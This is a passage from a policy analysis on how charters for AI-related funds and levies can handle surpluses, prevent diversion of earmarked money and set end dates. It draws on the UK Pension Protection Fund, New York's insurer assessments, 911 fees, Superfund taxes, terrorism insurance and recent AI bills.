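The fund was slow to cut the levy further because the law, to protect payers, did not let it rise by more than 25 per cent from one year to the next. From £45 million, the fund would have needed 12 years of maximum increases to get back to £620 million, and from zero it could never have charged a levy again. It therefore had a reason to keep collecting money it did not need. A pensions bill introduced in June 2025 proposed relaxing the rule, and the fund then charged ordinary schemes nothing for 2025/26.

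A charter for an AI fund can avoid this problem by measuring increases against the highest levy the law allows, not against the last bill. Suppose the maximum is $50 million and can rise by 10 per cent a year. The fund could charge nothing for three years and still collect up to $66.6 million in the fourth. Payers would still have a firm limit, and the fund would have no reason to keep the levy up to protect its future income.

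People the fund was already paying also sought a share of its reserves. The fund did not raise pensions earned before April 1997 with inflation, even if the original scheme had promised to do so. A pension of £10,000 that began in 2005 and never rose had lost about two-fifths of its purchasing power by 2025. In its November 2025 budget, the government announced that from January 2027 pre-1997 pensions would rise with prices, by up to 2.5 per cent a year, for members whose original schemes provided for increases. The change also applies to the Financial Assistance Scheme, which covers earlier pension failures and is largely paid for by general taxes.

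This is mandate expansion, because the fund will permanently pay for something its first charter excluded. But the expansion is modest and open. The money goes to the same people for the same kind of loss, and brings their pensions closer to what their employers had promised. A 2024 proposal would have gone beyond better compensation and added a new service, a consolidator run by the fund's board for pension schemes whose employers were still in business.

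Employers can reasonably object to the new increases, arguing that any surplus belongs to them because they paid the levy for years. Members can answer that much of the reserve came from investment returns and from their own failed schemes. Both groups helped build the reserve, and the original charter had no rule for dividing a surplus.

### Refund, holiday, cap or new spending

A charter should define a surplus before anyone has to argue over one. For a fund that covers rare losses, the surplus is only the part of the balance above a target reserve:

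*surplus = balance − target reserve*

The target can follow the size of the risk. In the US, for example, the regulator sets banks' deposit insurance charges with regard to a reserve ratio, which is the fund's balance divided by the deposits it insures. An AI fund has no equally good measure of its risk, so an independent actuary would need to recalculate the target every few years and publish the assumptions.

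Suppose a fund has a balance of $700 million and a target of $500 million. It collects $100 million a year and spends $60 million. The table shows what the fund could do with the $200 million surplus, assuming it earns no interest.

| Choice | What happens to the money | Advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Payers get $200 million back, but the balance then grows by $40 million a year | Removes the surplus at once | The levy is still too high |
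| Levy holiday | The balance reaches the target after three years and four months | Simple, and rewards current payers | Someone has to restart the levy |
| Balance cap | The levy stops above the target and then settles at $60 million a year | Works without a new decision | A wrong target could leave the fund short |
| New spending | A $40 million programme uses the yearly excess, and the balance stays at $700 million | May meet a real need | The programme may outlast the surplus |

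New spending looks affordable in this example as long as nothing else changes. If claims double to $120 million a year, the fund will lose $60 million a year and run out in under 12 years. Without the new programme, it would lose only $20 million a year and last 35 years. The people who depend on the programme will ask for a higher levy, and the payers will face a permanent charge for a programme that was started to use a surplus.

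Refunds are the clearest way to keep a levy tied to its purpose, but someone has to decide who receives them. A company that paid for ten years may have closed or merged, while one that joined last year has paid very little. Refunds in proportion to past payments are fairer than equal shares. However, the prospect of a refund may give payers a reason to press for fewer claims to succeed.

A levy holiday requires no payments out of the fund, but it may not reduce the balance. The nuclear waste fee has been zero since 2014, yet the fund still grows by nearly $2 billion a year from interest. A rule for surpluses therefore has to cover investment income as well as the levy.

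A balance cap is the best default for an AI compensation fund. The levy would fall automatically as the balance approached the target, and payers would receive refunds if the balance stayed well above the target, say by 20 per cent for three years. For an oversight body such as New York's AI office, which needs only a small reserve, it would be simpler to credit any surplus against payers' next bills.

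New spending should remain possible, because the Pension Protection Fund's members had a good case for it. But a legislature should have to approve it, as it would any other change of purpose, with a published estimate of its cost over decades. A pension of £10,000 that rises by 2.5 per cent a year costs £250 more in the first year but £2,801 more in the tenth. If the surplus cannot cover the later years, the legislature should specify in law who will pay for them.

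## Keeping the money for its stated purpose

Even if a fund has a narrow mandate, a sensible levy and a rule for surpluses, a later government can spend its money on something else. Most charters include protections against this, ranging from a name with no legal force to a constitutional clause. New York's charges on insurance companies had several of these protections, but the state still used the money for fire prevention, building codes and public health.

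### Seven protections, from weak to strong

| Protection | What it stops | How a government can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| A label, such as "trust fund" | Careless misuse, because critics can point to the promise | Ignore it |
| A separate account | Money vanishing unnoticed into the general budget | Charge other programmes to the account |
| A closed list of permitted uses | Generous readings by administrators | Add to the list |
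| A ban on transfers | Moving cash to the treasury or another agency | Have the other agency send the fund a bill |
| Refund of unspent money | Overcharging to build up a balance | Spend everything, or cancel the refund in time |
| A payer's right to sue | Officials breaking any of the rules above | Change the rules by passing a law |
| Constitutional protection | A legislature changing the rules by ordinary vote | Amend the constitution, or cut other spending on the same purpose |

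A closed list of permitted uses limits what a fund's money can buy, whereas a separate account only lets auditors follow the money. For example, "Grants for testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, and the cost of awarding them" leaves an administrator much less discretion than "activities that support AI safety".

A ban on transfers to the general budget also has to cover payments for other agencies' staff and programmes. Otherwise, a police cybercrime unit could charge an AI safety fund $5 million a year for "incident response" without breaking the ban, because no cash would move to the general budget.

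A refund rule removes the incentive to overcharge, but it applies only to unspent money. The New York State Assembly's *NY A08808*, a budget bill from the 2023–24 session, would have returned unused money from a charge on gas and electricity companies in proportion to what each had paid. The charge would also have covered another department's climate-related expenses.

A right to sue is useful only if its holder has a reason to use it. When an assessment divides a fund's budget among payers, each added programme raises their bills, which gives them a reason to object. A fixed-rate levy removes that reason, because a developer that owes $10 million owes the same whether the money goes to safety research or to prisons. A charter with a fixed rate should therefore also let the fund's intended beneficiaries sue.

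Most of these rules are ordinary law, and a legislature can override them with a later law that applies "notwithstanding" anything to the contrary. A constitutional clause is harder to override. In 2016, Illinois voters approved one that reserves revenue from transport taxes and fees for transport. Road builders sued Cook County, accusing it of spending such revenue on other things, and in 2022 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the clause covered the county's taxes and let the case go ahead. But few legislatures would amend a constitution for a new AI fund, and a mistake in the wording would be very hard to correct.

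### New York's charges on insurers

Insurers based in New York pay for the state department that regulates them. The department bills each one quarterly, based on an estimate of the year's costs. At the end of the year, insurers that have paid too little make up the difference, and those that have paid too much can have a refund or a credit. The money is kept in a separate account for this stated purpose, and the insurers can afford lawyers.

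The state used the money elsewhere in two ways. It included other agencies' programmes in the department's budget, a practice known as sub-allocation, so that insurers paid for them as if they were costs of regulation. It also collected more than the department spent and moved the difference into the state's general fund.

Sub-allocation involved much more money. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurers Group Sues State of New York*, the New York Insurance Association said sub-allocations had grown from $14 million to $317 million within ten years. By 2010 they made up about 70 per cent of the $455 million total assessment. The association's president later told Insurance Journal that the recipients included the departments of health, corrections and state, and the attorney general's office.

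These figures come from one side in a lawsuit, and they are not all consistent. The association also said that assessments had nearly doubled since 2008. But PropertyCasualty360's *NYIA Opposes Tax Proposal* (2008) put the assessment at more than $340 million in December of that year, and $455 million is only about a third more. The same article supports the claim that sub-allocations grew quickly. They stood at $111 million, and the governor wanted to add $140 million as part of a package to reduce the state's deficit, which a charge on insurers can do only if it replaces other state revenue.

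The transfers to the general fund were smaller. Starting in February 2009, the legislature passed six laws that based the assessment on the department's budget instead of its actual costs and allowed the state to take money left over. One law capped the amount at $4.5 million, another at $575 million, and the last had no cap. The state made six transfers totaling a little over $89 million.

The association and six insurers sued in January 2010. They lost in the trial court in 2015 and on appeal in 2016, when Justice Clark wrote for a unanimous panel of five (*New York Ins. Assn., Inc. v State of New York*, 2016). In June 2017 the New York Court of Appeals denied the insurers' request for further appeal (*New York Ins. Ass'n v. State*, 2017). That denial left the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

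### Why the insurers lost

Much of the case failed because the insurers sued too late. They argued that officials had exceeded their powers by billing them for other agencies' programmes. New York allows four months to bring such a challenge, and the court counted from each quarterly bill rather than from the final settlement at the end of the year. The association complained of a practice more than a decade old, but the court could consider only the bill of 5 November 2009.

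That bill was lawful because the legislature had ordered officials to send it. One of the six laws required the assessment to equal the department's budget for the year, "notwithstanding" the older rule that insurers paid only the department's expenses. That budget included the other agencies' programmes.

The insurers also argued that the charges were really taxes. New York's constitution requires a tax law to state the tax and its object distinctly. Fees are exempt from this requirement, but a tax hidden in a regulator's budget might not meet it. Clark explained that courts look at how a government uses the money, whatever it calls the charge. The charge counts as a tax if the spending is not "reasonably necessary" to the regulator's purposes, or if the payers are not its main beneficiaries or do not benefit in proportion.

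The state submitted sworn statements from employees who helped run the disputed programmes, describing what each was for and whom it helped. The panel found that these statements connected every programme to the department's purposes, "explicitly or implicitly". The insurers then had to produce evidence that raised a real dispute about the programmes, and the panel concluded that they had not. This part of the ruling therefore depends partly on the evidence in one case, and better evidence against the prison programmes, for example, might have led to a trial.

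The insurers argued that the $89 million was their property and that the state had taken it. The panel agreed that the refund rule created a property right, but held that the right did not take effect until the end of the financial year, when the department could work out who had overpaid. The legislature passed each of the six laws before the relevant year ended, so it cancelled the refunds in time.

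The insurers never argued that the six laws themselves imposed an unconstitutional tax, so the panel did not decide the point. That may have been their best argument, because the state could say that fire inspections helped insurers but would have had difficulty saying the same of money in the general fund.

### The state's side

The state's defence is easier to judge from a list of programmes. PEF, a union of state employees, published the governor's budget proposal for 2025–26, which still charged several of them to the Insurance Department Account. Out of $249 million for the insurance programme, about $153 million was for regulation and consumer services. Much of the rest was for work that few people would call insurance regulation:

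- $25.6 million for fire prevention and a state fire reporting system
- $15.5 million for prescription forms that are hard to forge
- $15.2 million for a community health centre programme
- $13.3 million for the state building code.

The account also paid for investigations of car insurance fraud and of brokers' practices, which plainly concern insurers.

Fire prevention also has a good claim to the money. Fewer fires mean fewer insurance payouts, and insurers collectively gain from inspections that no single company would pay for. Forged prescriptions can cost health insurers money. The legislature also publicly approved this spending in one budget after another. If the state had used general taxes, people who bought no insurance would have paid for services that saved insurers money.

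This argument has no obvious limit. Policing reduces theft claims, road repairs reduce car crashes, and clean water reduces medical bills. If a programme qualifies because it lowers insured losses, an insurance levy can pay for most of what a state does. The court's test requires spending to be reasonably necessary to the regulator's purposes, which ought to be a stricter standard. But the panel accepted all the programmes together without explaining how any one of them passed.

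New York either diverted the money or expanded the mandate, depending on whether one accepts the sworn statements. If the programmes served the department's purposes, as the court held, the state read an old mandate very broadly. The transfers to the general fund are much closer to plain diversion, although the legislature authorised those as well.

### The same department and a new levy

The Department of Financial Services, which took over insurance regulation in 2011, will also collect the RAISE Act assessment from AI developers. The current rule for insurers, in New York State Senate's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department* (2022), and the rule for developers both cover "operating expenses, including all direct and indirect costs", but they differ in other ways.

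| | Insurers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Costs covered | Those "solely attributable" to regulating insurers, plus anything chargeable in 2009–10 | Those of "administering the obligations imposed by this article" |
| How payers divide the cost | By premiums received in New York | "Pro rata", with no measure named |
| Overpayments | Credit against the next bill, then a refund | No rule |
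| Ban on transfers or on paying for other agencies | None | None |

The insurers' rule is looser than the word "solely" suggests, because the same sentence also allows any expenses that the department could lawfully charge in 2009–10, one of the years in dispute. That gives the state a good argument for including the fire inspections, which "solely" would otherwise seem to exclude. The developers' wording lacks "solely", but it has no such exception. It ties the levy to one article of state law, so an agency that wanted a share of the money would have to show that its work helped to administer that article.

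Developers that overpay are worse off than the insurers, who at least had a property right that the legislature could cancel. A developer might struggle to show that it had any right to the money.

The comparison does not show that New York will use developers' money for other things. The legislature, not the department, made the decisive changes to the insurers' assessment. It was short of money at the time, and it acted through budget laws that would have overridden almost any wording. For now, legislators seem more inclined to keep the AI office small. The New York State Senate's *SFY 2026-27 Adopted Budget Report* shows that they gave it $10.4 million, about half of the $21.2 million the governor had requested.

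Money could also move in the other direction, from insurers and banks to the AI office. Under the department's general rule, insurers, banks and virtual currency firms share any operating expenses that their own assessments do not cover. The New York State Senate's text of the rule exempts each group from costs that benefit only another of the three, but not from the costs of overseeing AI. Read literally, it could make a small bank help pay for the AI office if developers' payments fell short. The office also began hiring before the developers' assessment takes effect in January 2027. All of the department's proposed operating budget for 2025–26 came from special revenue such as assessments, and none from general taxes. If the same is true in 2026–27, other regulated firms may be paying for the AI office's first months.

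New York could close most of these gaps with a few sentences in the law. These could put developers' payments in a separate account, bar the department from charging them for any other agency's programmes, and require it to bill them only after it has spent the money. Billing afterwards would protect developers better than a refund rule, because there would be no overpayment for a budget law to take. The department would need a small cash reserve to pay its staff until developers paid their bills; at the current budget, three months' costs would be about $2.6 million.

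If the department prefers to bill in advance, it could settle accounts every quarter instead of every year. Under the court's reasoning, a developer's right to a refund would then take effect every three months, and a late change in the law could affect only one quarter's money. A future legislature could still pass a "notwithstanding" law at the start of a year, but these changes would make it do so openly and before collecting the money.

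### 911 telephone fees

Americans pay for the 911 emergency number mainly through phone bill fees set by state and local governments. A 2008 federal law allows these fees on mobile and internet-based phone services only if the money supports 911, and it requires the FCC to report to Congress each year on how states spend the fees.

The law originally counted money as diverted only if a state spent it on something other than the purpose "specified" for the fee, and the states themselves specified that purpose. A state could therefore change its own law to let the fee pay for police cars, and buying them would not count as diversion.

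Congress closed the gap in December 2020 by telling the FCC to decide which uses of 911 fees are acceptable. Since October 2021, the FCC's rules have allowed spending only on supporting and providing 911 services and on running the centres that answer the calls. The rules give examples of acceptable and unacceptable spending, and a state can petition for approval of other uses. States may also charge a single fee for 911 and other public safety work, under conditions that protect the 911 share.

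In 2023, states and other jurisdictions collected $4.03 billion in 911 fees and spent $215.7 million of it, or 5.35 per cent, on things other than 911, according to the FCC's *Sixteenth Annual Report to Congress* (2024). The FCC named New York, New Jersey and Nevada as the states where this happened, though in Nevada only local governments were responsible. All three used some of the money for other public safety programmes. New York and New Jersey also used some for purposes that were unrelated to public safety or that they did not specify.

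The share was 9.7 per cent in 2017, when the FCC named six states and one territory, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Issues Annual Report on State 911 Fees* (2018). The new rules cannot explain all of the improvement, because the share had already dropped to a little over 7 per cent in the FCC's next report and to about 6.6 per cent in the one after that, which NGA911's *Where Your 911 Fees Actually Go* cites. Years of bad publicity may have helped. Figures from before and after 2021 are also not strictly comparable, because the definition changed.

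Publicity has had less effect on New York and New Jersey, which the FCC named in both 2017 and 2023. Some state laws expressly permit the diversion, so officials who move the money may be obeying their own legislature, as they were with the insurers. Phone customers also have little reason to fight, because the fees come to about $12 a year for each US resident and only about 65 cents of that is diverted. Meanwhile, many states told the FCC that a shortage of money had worsened service and caused staffing problems at call centres.

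The FCC's figures depend on what states report about themselves. Georgia, for example, based its estimate of the cost of 911 on data from just over half of its main call centres. An AI fund with a handful of payers could have much better records. Its charter should also have someone other than the body that spends the money decide which uses are permitted, following the change Congress made in 2020.

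### The Abandoned Mine Reclamation Fund

Congress created the Abandoned Mine Reclamation Fund in the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977. Coal companies pay a fee on each ton they mine, originally 35 cents for surface coal and 15 cents for most underground coal. The fund's main purpose was to repair land and water damaged by old mines that nobody was responsible for restoring.

For years Congress spent less on repairs than the fees brought in, partly because leaving the money unspent made the federal deficit look smaller. The balance grew to more than $1 billion, and from the early 1990s it earned interest. In 1992 Congress assigned some of the interest to health care for retired union miners whose former employers had gone out of business. In 2006 it added two more union health plans and allowed general tax revenue to cover any shortfall in the interest. A 2019 law authorised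 payments to the miners' union pension plan.

The health plans received interest on the coal fees, and the pension payments come from general taxes under the same part of the law, so it is not quite right to say, as people often do, that coal fees pay for pensions. The fees themselves, which Congress had protected better than the interest, remained reserved mainly for repairing the damage from mining.

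Congress expanded the fund's mandate openly, by amendment, and the retirees had a strong case. Their employers had promised them health care and then collapsed, while cleaning up a polluted stream could be put off for a few more years. But the sites that the fund was meant to repair still needed the work, and interest spent on health care could not restore them. If Congress had spent the fees on repairs as they came in, the fund would have earned little interest to spend on anything else.

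For an AI fund, the obvious precaution is to limit investment income to the same permitted uses as the levy. A $2 billion reserve earning 4 per cent would produce $80 million a year, enough to pay for a substantial programme without legislators having to raise a tax.

### When earmarked money replaces other money

A government can obey every rule in a charter and still leave the fund's purpose little better funded. This happens through substitution, when the government puts earmarked money into a programme and takes general money out.

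Suppose a government spends $50 million a year from general taxes on AI safety research. A new levy raises $40 million for the same research, and the government then cuts its own contribution to $15 million. Total spending is now $55 million. The useful measure is how much each earmarked dollar adds:

*extra spending per earmarked dollar = rise in total spending ÷ earmarked revenue*

The $40 million levy would have raised research spending by $5 million, or 12.5 cents per dollar levied. An auditor would find that all $40 million had gone to research, as the charter required. But the government could have spent the $35 million it no longer needed for research on whatever it wanted, and the developers' levy would in effect have paid for that spending.

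Substitution cannot be detected from accounts alone, because it depends on what a government would have done without the levy. In *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures* (2007), William Evans and Ping Zhang looked for it in US state lotteries, many of which promise their profits to schools. Using data from many states over many years, they tested whether school spending rose when earmarked profits rose, after allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends. They found that an extra dollar of earmarked profit raised school spending by more than half a dollar but less than a full dollar.

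On this evidence, the earmark worked, though less well than lottery advertisements suggested. The result may not be exact, because states choose when to start a lottery and some may have started one when they already planned to spend more on schools. It also comes from education, which already had large budgets, whereas a government that spends almost nothing on AI safety research has almost nothing to withdraw. Substitution there would more likely appear later, with general funding never growing because the levy seemed to have dealt with the problem.

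The usual remedy is to require a government to keep up its own spending. US education law has long required school districts to use certain federal grants to "supplement, not supplant" state and local money. An AI charter could set a baseline, such as the $50 million in the example adjusted for inflation, and reduce the levy by a dollar for every dollar the government spends below it. Developers would then have a reason to check the figures, but research would lose money twice, from the government's cut and from the lower levy. A milder rule would leave the levy alone but require the government to publish both amounts side by side every year and explain any fall in its own contribution.

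## Setting end dates and reviews

A sunset clause ends a law, levy or programme on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It appeals to people worried about mandate expansion because a fund's supporters have to find the votes to keep it, rather than its opponents having to find the votes to close it. In two well-known American cases, however, an end date did not stop the programme. The federal backstop for terrorism insurance that Congress set up in 2002 was supposed to last three years, and it is still running. The taxes that paid for cleaning up toxic waste sites expired in 1995, but the cleanup continued and general taxpayers took over much of the cost.

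### What a sunset clause can end

An end date can apply to the whole of a fund or to one part of it.

| What ends | What continues | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The levy | The programme and its duties | General taxpayers pay, or the work slows |
| The programme | The levy | Money builds up and attracts new uses |
| New claims | Payments on claims already accepted | Costs fall, but people whose harm appears late get nothing |
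| One added purpose | The levy and the core purpose | The fund returns to its original mandate |

US reactor owners kept paying the nuclear waste fee after work on the burial site had stopped, and the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's first deadline for claims passed before many people fell ill.

A clause that ends an added purpose should also end, on the same day, any levy increase that paid for it. Suppose an AI fund spends $20 million a year on testing models and, after an incident, adds a three-year retraining programme that costs $10 million a year. If developers pay a share of the fund's budget, their bills fall by a third when the programme ends. But if they pay a fixed rate that Congress raised to cover the programme, the fund will keep collecting an extra $10 million a year with no programme to spend it on.

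### Terrorism insurance since 2002

Before September 2001, commercial insurance usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers about $60 billion in current dollars, and terrorism cover then became hard to buy at almost any price. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer the cover and has the government share very large losses.

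Under the programme, insurers pay nothing in advance for the government's protection. *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* (Webel, 2025), testimony from a Congressional Research Service specialist, explains what would happen after an attack. The Treasury Secretary must certify the attack as terrorism, and insured losses for the year must exceed $200 million. Each insurer then bears losses up to a deductible of 20 per cent of its yearly premiums for the types of insurance covered. The Treasury pays 80 per cent of the rest, until total losses reach $100 billion. Afterwards it recovers some or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial policies, though this recovery is optional for the largest losses.

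The 2002 Act described the programme as temporary, with a "transitional period" in which private insurers could build up capacity. Congress has since passed five extensions, the latest in December 2026.

| Law | End date | Change in scope | Change in how losses are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | End of 2005 | Covered foreign terrorism only | Deductible of 7%, rising to 15%; government paid 90% above it; no trigger |
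| 2005 | End of 2007 | Dropped several types of insurance, including commercial vehicles and burglary | Deductible rose to 20%; government share fell to 85%; trigger of $50 million, then $100 million |
| 2007 | End of 2014 | Added domestic terrorism | No change to the deductible, trigger or government share; faster recovery of federal payments |
| 2015, after a 12-day lapse | End of 2020 | None | Trigger rose to $200 million and government share fell to 80%, both in yearly steps |
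| 2019 | End of 2027 | None | Essentially none |
| 2026 bill, awaiting signature | End of 2034 | None | Existing structure kept |

The changes in loss-sharing matter a great deal to an individual insurer. Under the 2003 terms, an insurer with $1 billion in covered premiums that lost $500 million in an attack would have borne the first $70 million, and the Treasury would have paid 90 per cent of the remaining $430 million, or $387 million. Under today's terms, the insurer would bear the first $200 million and the Treasury would pay $240 million.

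The end dates therefore gave Congress repeated chances to reduce the government's exposure, and it used two of them. It also used one to add domestic terrorism, which Webel calls the only expansion since 2002. But the programme also grew between renewals. In 2016 the Treasury issued guidance that a new category of insurance, cyber liability, came under the Act. The Act contains almost nothing about cyberterrorism, and a sunset clause does not stop officials from interpreting a mandate while the law is in force.

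Inflation has also changed the programme, because its dollar amounts are fixed. The Treasury can certify an attack only if it causes more than $5 million in insured losses. That threshold would now be nearly $9 million if it had kept up with prices, and the programme's $100 billion ceiling would be nearly $180 billion. In real terms, inflation has made certification slightly easier and greatly reduced the most the programme could cover, without a vote on either change.

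The programme has not become unnecessary, although its founders hoped it would. No attack has qualified for payment, and insurers collected an estimated $68.3 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2023. Their combined capital has roughly doubled since 2002, after adjusting for inflation. Yet they have made little progress towards a private replacement, partly because attacks are rare, governments keep much of the data secret and terrorists change their methods. Free federal protection may also give insurers little incentive to build one. The programme once lapsed for twelve days, but that was too short to show which explanation matters more.

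Few members of Congress wanted to let the programme expire in 2027. In June 2026 the House voted 373–15 for an extension that would have raised the certification minimum to $10 million starting in 2029, according to the Real Estate Roundtable's *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance*. The Senate unanimously passed a simpler extension in September. On 8 December the House accepted the Senate's version and sent it to President Trump, as Hemenway (2026) reported in *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*.

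### The Superfund taxes

The Superfund programme cleans up land contaminated by hazardous waste. The companies responsible are supposed to pay, but some have gone bankrupt and others cannot be found. Congress created a trust fund in 1980 to clean up the sites they left behind, and financed it with taxes on crude oil, imported petroleum products and 42 basic chemicals.

In 1986 Congress added a Superfund tax on the income of large companies, whether or not they had anything to do with hazardous substances. All the Superfund taxes expired at the end of 1995. The fund had spent the remaining proceeds by the end of fiscal year 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025).

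The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still had to clean up the sites. GAO's *Superfund* (2015) shows what happened between fiscal years 1999 and 2013, with money in constant 2013 dollars:

- Yearly appropriations fell from about $2 billion to about $1.1 billion.
- The number of priority sites outside federal land rose from 1,054 to 1,158.
- The number of cleanup projects completed each year fell by about 37 per cent.
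- The number of sites where all construction was finished each year fell by about 84 per cent.

New work slowed as well. The campaign group Public Interest Network (2022) counted 91 cleanup projects begun in 1999 and 14 in 2021, when a lack of money held up another 37. Probst (2017) told a Senate committee that such counts miss less visible delays, including studies stretched over more years and contaminated sites that the EPA never added to its list.

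The lapse of the taxes does not explain all of this. Even when the taxes were in force, Congress had to approve the spending each year, and it could have replaced all the lost revenue from general funds. EPA officials also told GAO that the remaining sites were more complex. The end of the taxes probably made cuts more likely, because cleanup then had to compete with everything else that general taxes pay for.

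Congress brought back the chemical taxes in July 2022 at double their old rates, and the petroleum tax in January 2023. It also lowered the threshold for taxing imported substances from 50 to 20 per cent taxable chemicals, which could bring in new payers. The EPA can now spend the tax revenue without waiting for a yearly appropriation.

At first the taxes raised much less than the government had expected. It had forecast about $2.5 billion for fiscal year 2024, but later cut its estimate to about $1.2 billion. The sums were still substantial, and GAO's *Superfund* (Gómez 2025) reports that the programme could spend $1.44 billion that year from taxes collected the year before, on top of its ordinary appropriation of $537 million.

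The pace of cleanup has not yet recovered. EPA's *Superfund Remedial Annual Accomplishments Metrics Fiscal Year 2025* lists 72 completed construction projects, but only one site where all construction was finished. By Probst's count, the average from 2000 to 2017 was 27 such sites a year. A large cleanup can take many years, so projects that began when the taxes returned may not yet be complete.

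The petroleum tax is now permanent, while the chemical taxes end in December 2031. On the 2024 estimates, losing the chemical taxes would remove about two-fifths of the tax revenue and leave oil companies paying all the rest. Chemical companies already want the taxes to end sooner. A briefing from their trade association, the American Chemistry Council, describes repeal bills that members of Congress introduced in early 2025, less than three years after collection resumed.

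The Superfund's purpose barely changed during the years without the taxes, but different people paid for it. A charter can avoid this shift in who pays by giving a levy and the duties it funds the same end date. If legislators might renew the duties and forget the levy, the charter could provide that renewing one automatically renews the other.

### Do sunset clauses end programmes?

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the law professor Jacob Gersen argued that legislatures should generally prefer temporary laws when they respond to newly recognised risks, because they know least about a risk when they first act on it. A permanent law is hard to pass but then stays in force without further effort, whereas supporters of a temporary law have to win again later, when everyone knows more about how it works.

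Many US states have tried this. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, requiring agencies to justify their existence periodically or close. In a 1990 survey, the political scientist Richard Kearney found that 36 states had adopted such laws and that 12 of those had since repealed or suspended theirs. The reviews took a lot of time, and many legislators doubted that the results were worth it.

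Even states that kept up the reviews seldom ended the rules they reviewed. Occupational licensing was a frequent subject of sunset review, but *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, a 2015 study by Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons, found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. Members of a licensed occupation usually fight to keep out competitors, while customers hardly notice the cost.

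Some agencies deserved to survive, and others improved because a review was coming, so a low closure rate does not prove that the reviews failed. Still, the evidence suggests that drafters should expect a sunset clause to reopen negotiations over a programme rather than end it. The terrorism insurance renewals fit this pattern, as do Congress's several renewals of the Price-Anderson nuclear accident system.

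### What each renewal costs

Organised groups can prepare for a renewal years ahead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Support for S. 4395, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act* (2026) urged a Senate committee to approve the extension days after the 25th anniversary of the September 11th attacks. Insurers, property developers and lenders had reason to take part, but no comparable group represented the taxpayers who carry the risk.

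Lobbying over an AI compensation fund could instead push toward letting it expire. The developers who pay for the fund would know when it was due to end, while its future beneficiaries would not yet know that they needed it. Delaying renewal by a few months would be enough to close the fund, so developers would not have to persuade a majority to abolish it. An end date meant to limit expansion could therefore become the easiest way to close a fund that was working properly.

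More frequent renewals increase this danger. If each renewal has a 10 per cent chance of failing, a fund renewed every seven years has an 81 per cent chance of lasting 20 years, compared with 53 per cent for one renewed every three years. Each renewal also lets legislators add a purpose in exchange for a vote.

Uncertainty begins well before the end date. Insurers were already negotiating policies that ran past the end of 2027, and builders often need terrorism cover before a bank will lend to them. When the programme lapsed at the end of 2014, exclusions that insurers had already written into policies took effect. Senators sponsoring the latest extension say in *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation* (Office of Senator Mike Crapo) that this made cover "effectively unavailable" nationwide. They were arguing for the bill, and Webel is more cautious about how widely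 insurers would exclude terrorism if the programme ended permanently.

The chance of a disaster during a lapse depends mainly on the lapse's length. For a catastrophe with a 2 per cent annual chance, the risk is about one in 1,500 during a 12-day lapse, about 4 per cent over two years, and about 41 per cent over 26 years, roughly the length of the lapse in the Superfund taxes. A charter could prevent short lapses by continuing cover for up to a year after the end date if a renewal bill is still before the legislature.

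Victims of an attack that happens before a fund ends should still be able to claim after it ends, even if the harm only appears then, and developers should still have to pay the levy for those claims. Under the 2019 extension of the terrorism insurance law, the programme would end in December 2027, but the Treasury would have until September 2029 to collect mandatory surcharges. An AI charter could say: "The fund shall not cover incidents that begin after 31 December 2033, but shall pay valid claims from earlier incidents."

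### Expiry terms in two federal AI bills

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed outside auditors. These requirements and a freeze on state laws about how companies develop AI models would end after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

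Giving the duties and the freeze the same end date is sensible. Developers would want Congress to renew the freeze, and safety advocates would want it to renew the duties, so each side would have something to trade. If only the duties expired, developers would keep their protection from state laws without the federal obligations that had justified it.

The draft would pay for federal oversight from general taxes, not a levy. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, it would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, in fiscal years 2027 to 2029. This would permit the spending but not supply the money. If the bill became law in March 2027, the duties would last until March 2030, but the authorised funding would end in September 2029.

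Three years would leave little time to learn whether the law worked. Developers would have a year to publish their first frameworks, so in this example the frameworks might not appear until March 2028. The latest terrorism insurance renewal took almost 15 months from the House hearing at which Webel testified to the final vote, although hardly anyone opposed it. At that pace, renewal would have to begin in December 2028, after only nine months of experience with the published frameworks.

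Obernolte's next bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, would permanently bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in matters such as safety disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Because of the word "new", it could be argued either way whether the bill would displace laws already in force, such as New York's. If it did, it would set no date for their possible return.

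The bill would charge developers a fee, but only to cover "the expenses of administering this subsection", which sets up a register of large frontier developers. The bill defines a large frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The fee would not pay for licensing auditors, reading incident reports or issuing emergency orders. That work would depend on general appropriations, and the bill authorises none.

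This fee would have a much narrower mandate than New York's assessment. If Congress later gave the federal regulator more work under another part of the Act, the fee would not rise to pay for it. The wording protects payers well, even without an end date, but leaves most of the oversight without secure funding.

The bill relies on reviews instead of an expiry date. Officials would have to review the rules for safety frameworks at least once a year, and the size thresholds that decide which models and companies the law covers at least every two years. They could raise those thresholds but not lower them, so if cheaper training methods made smaller models dangerous, officials could not use the review to bring those models under the law. Raising the thresholds would reduce the number of companies covered and leave fewer to share the fee.

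The bill does set time limits on emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

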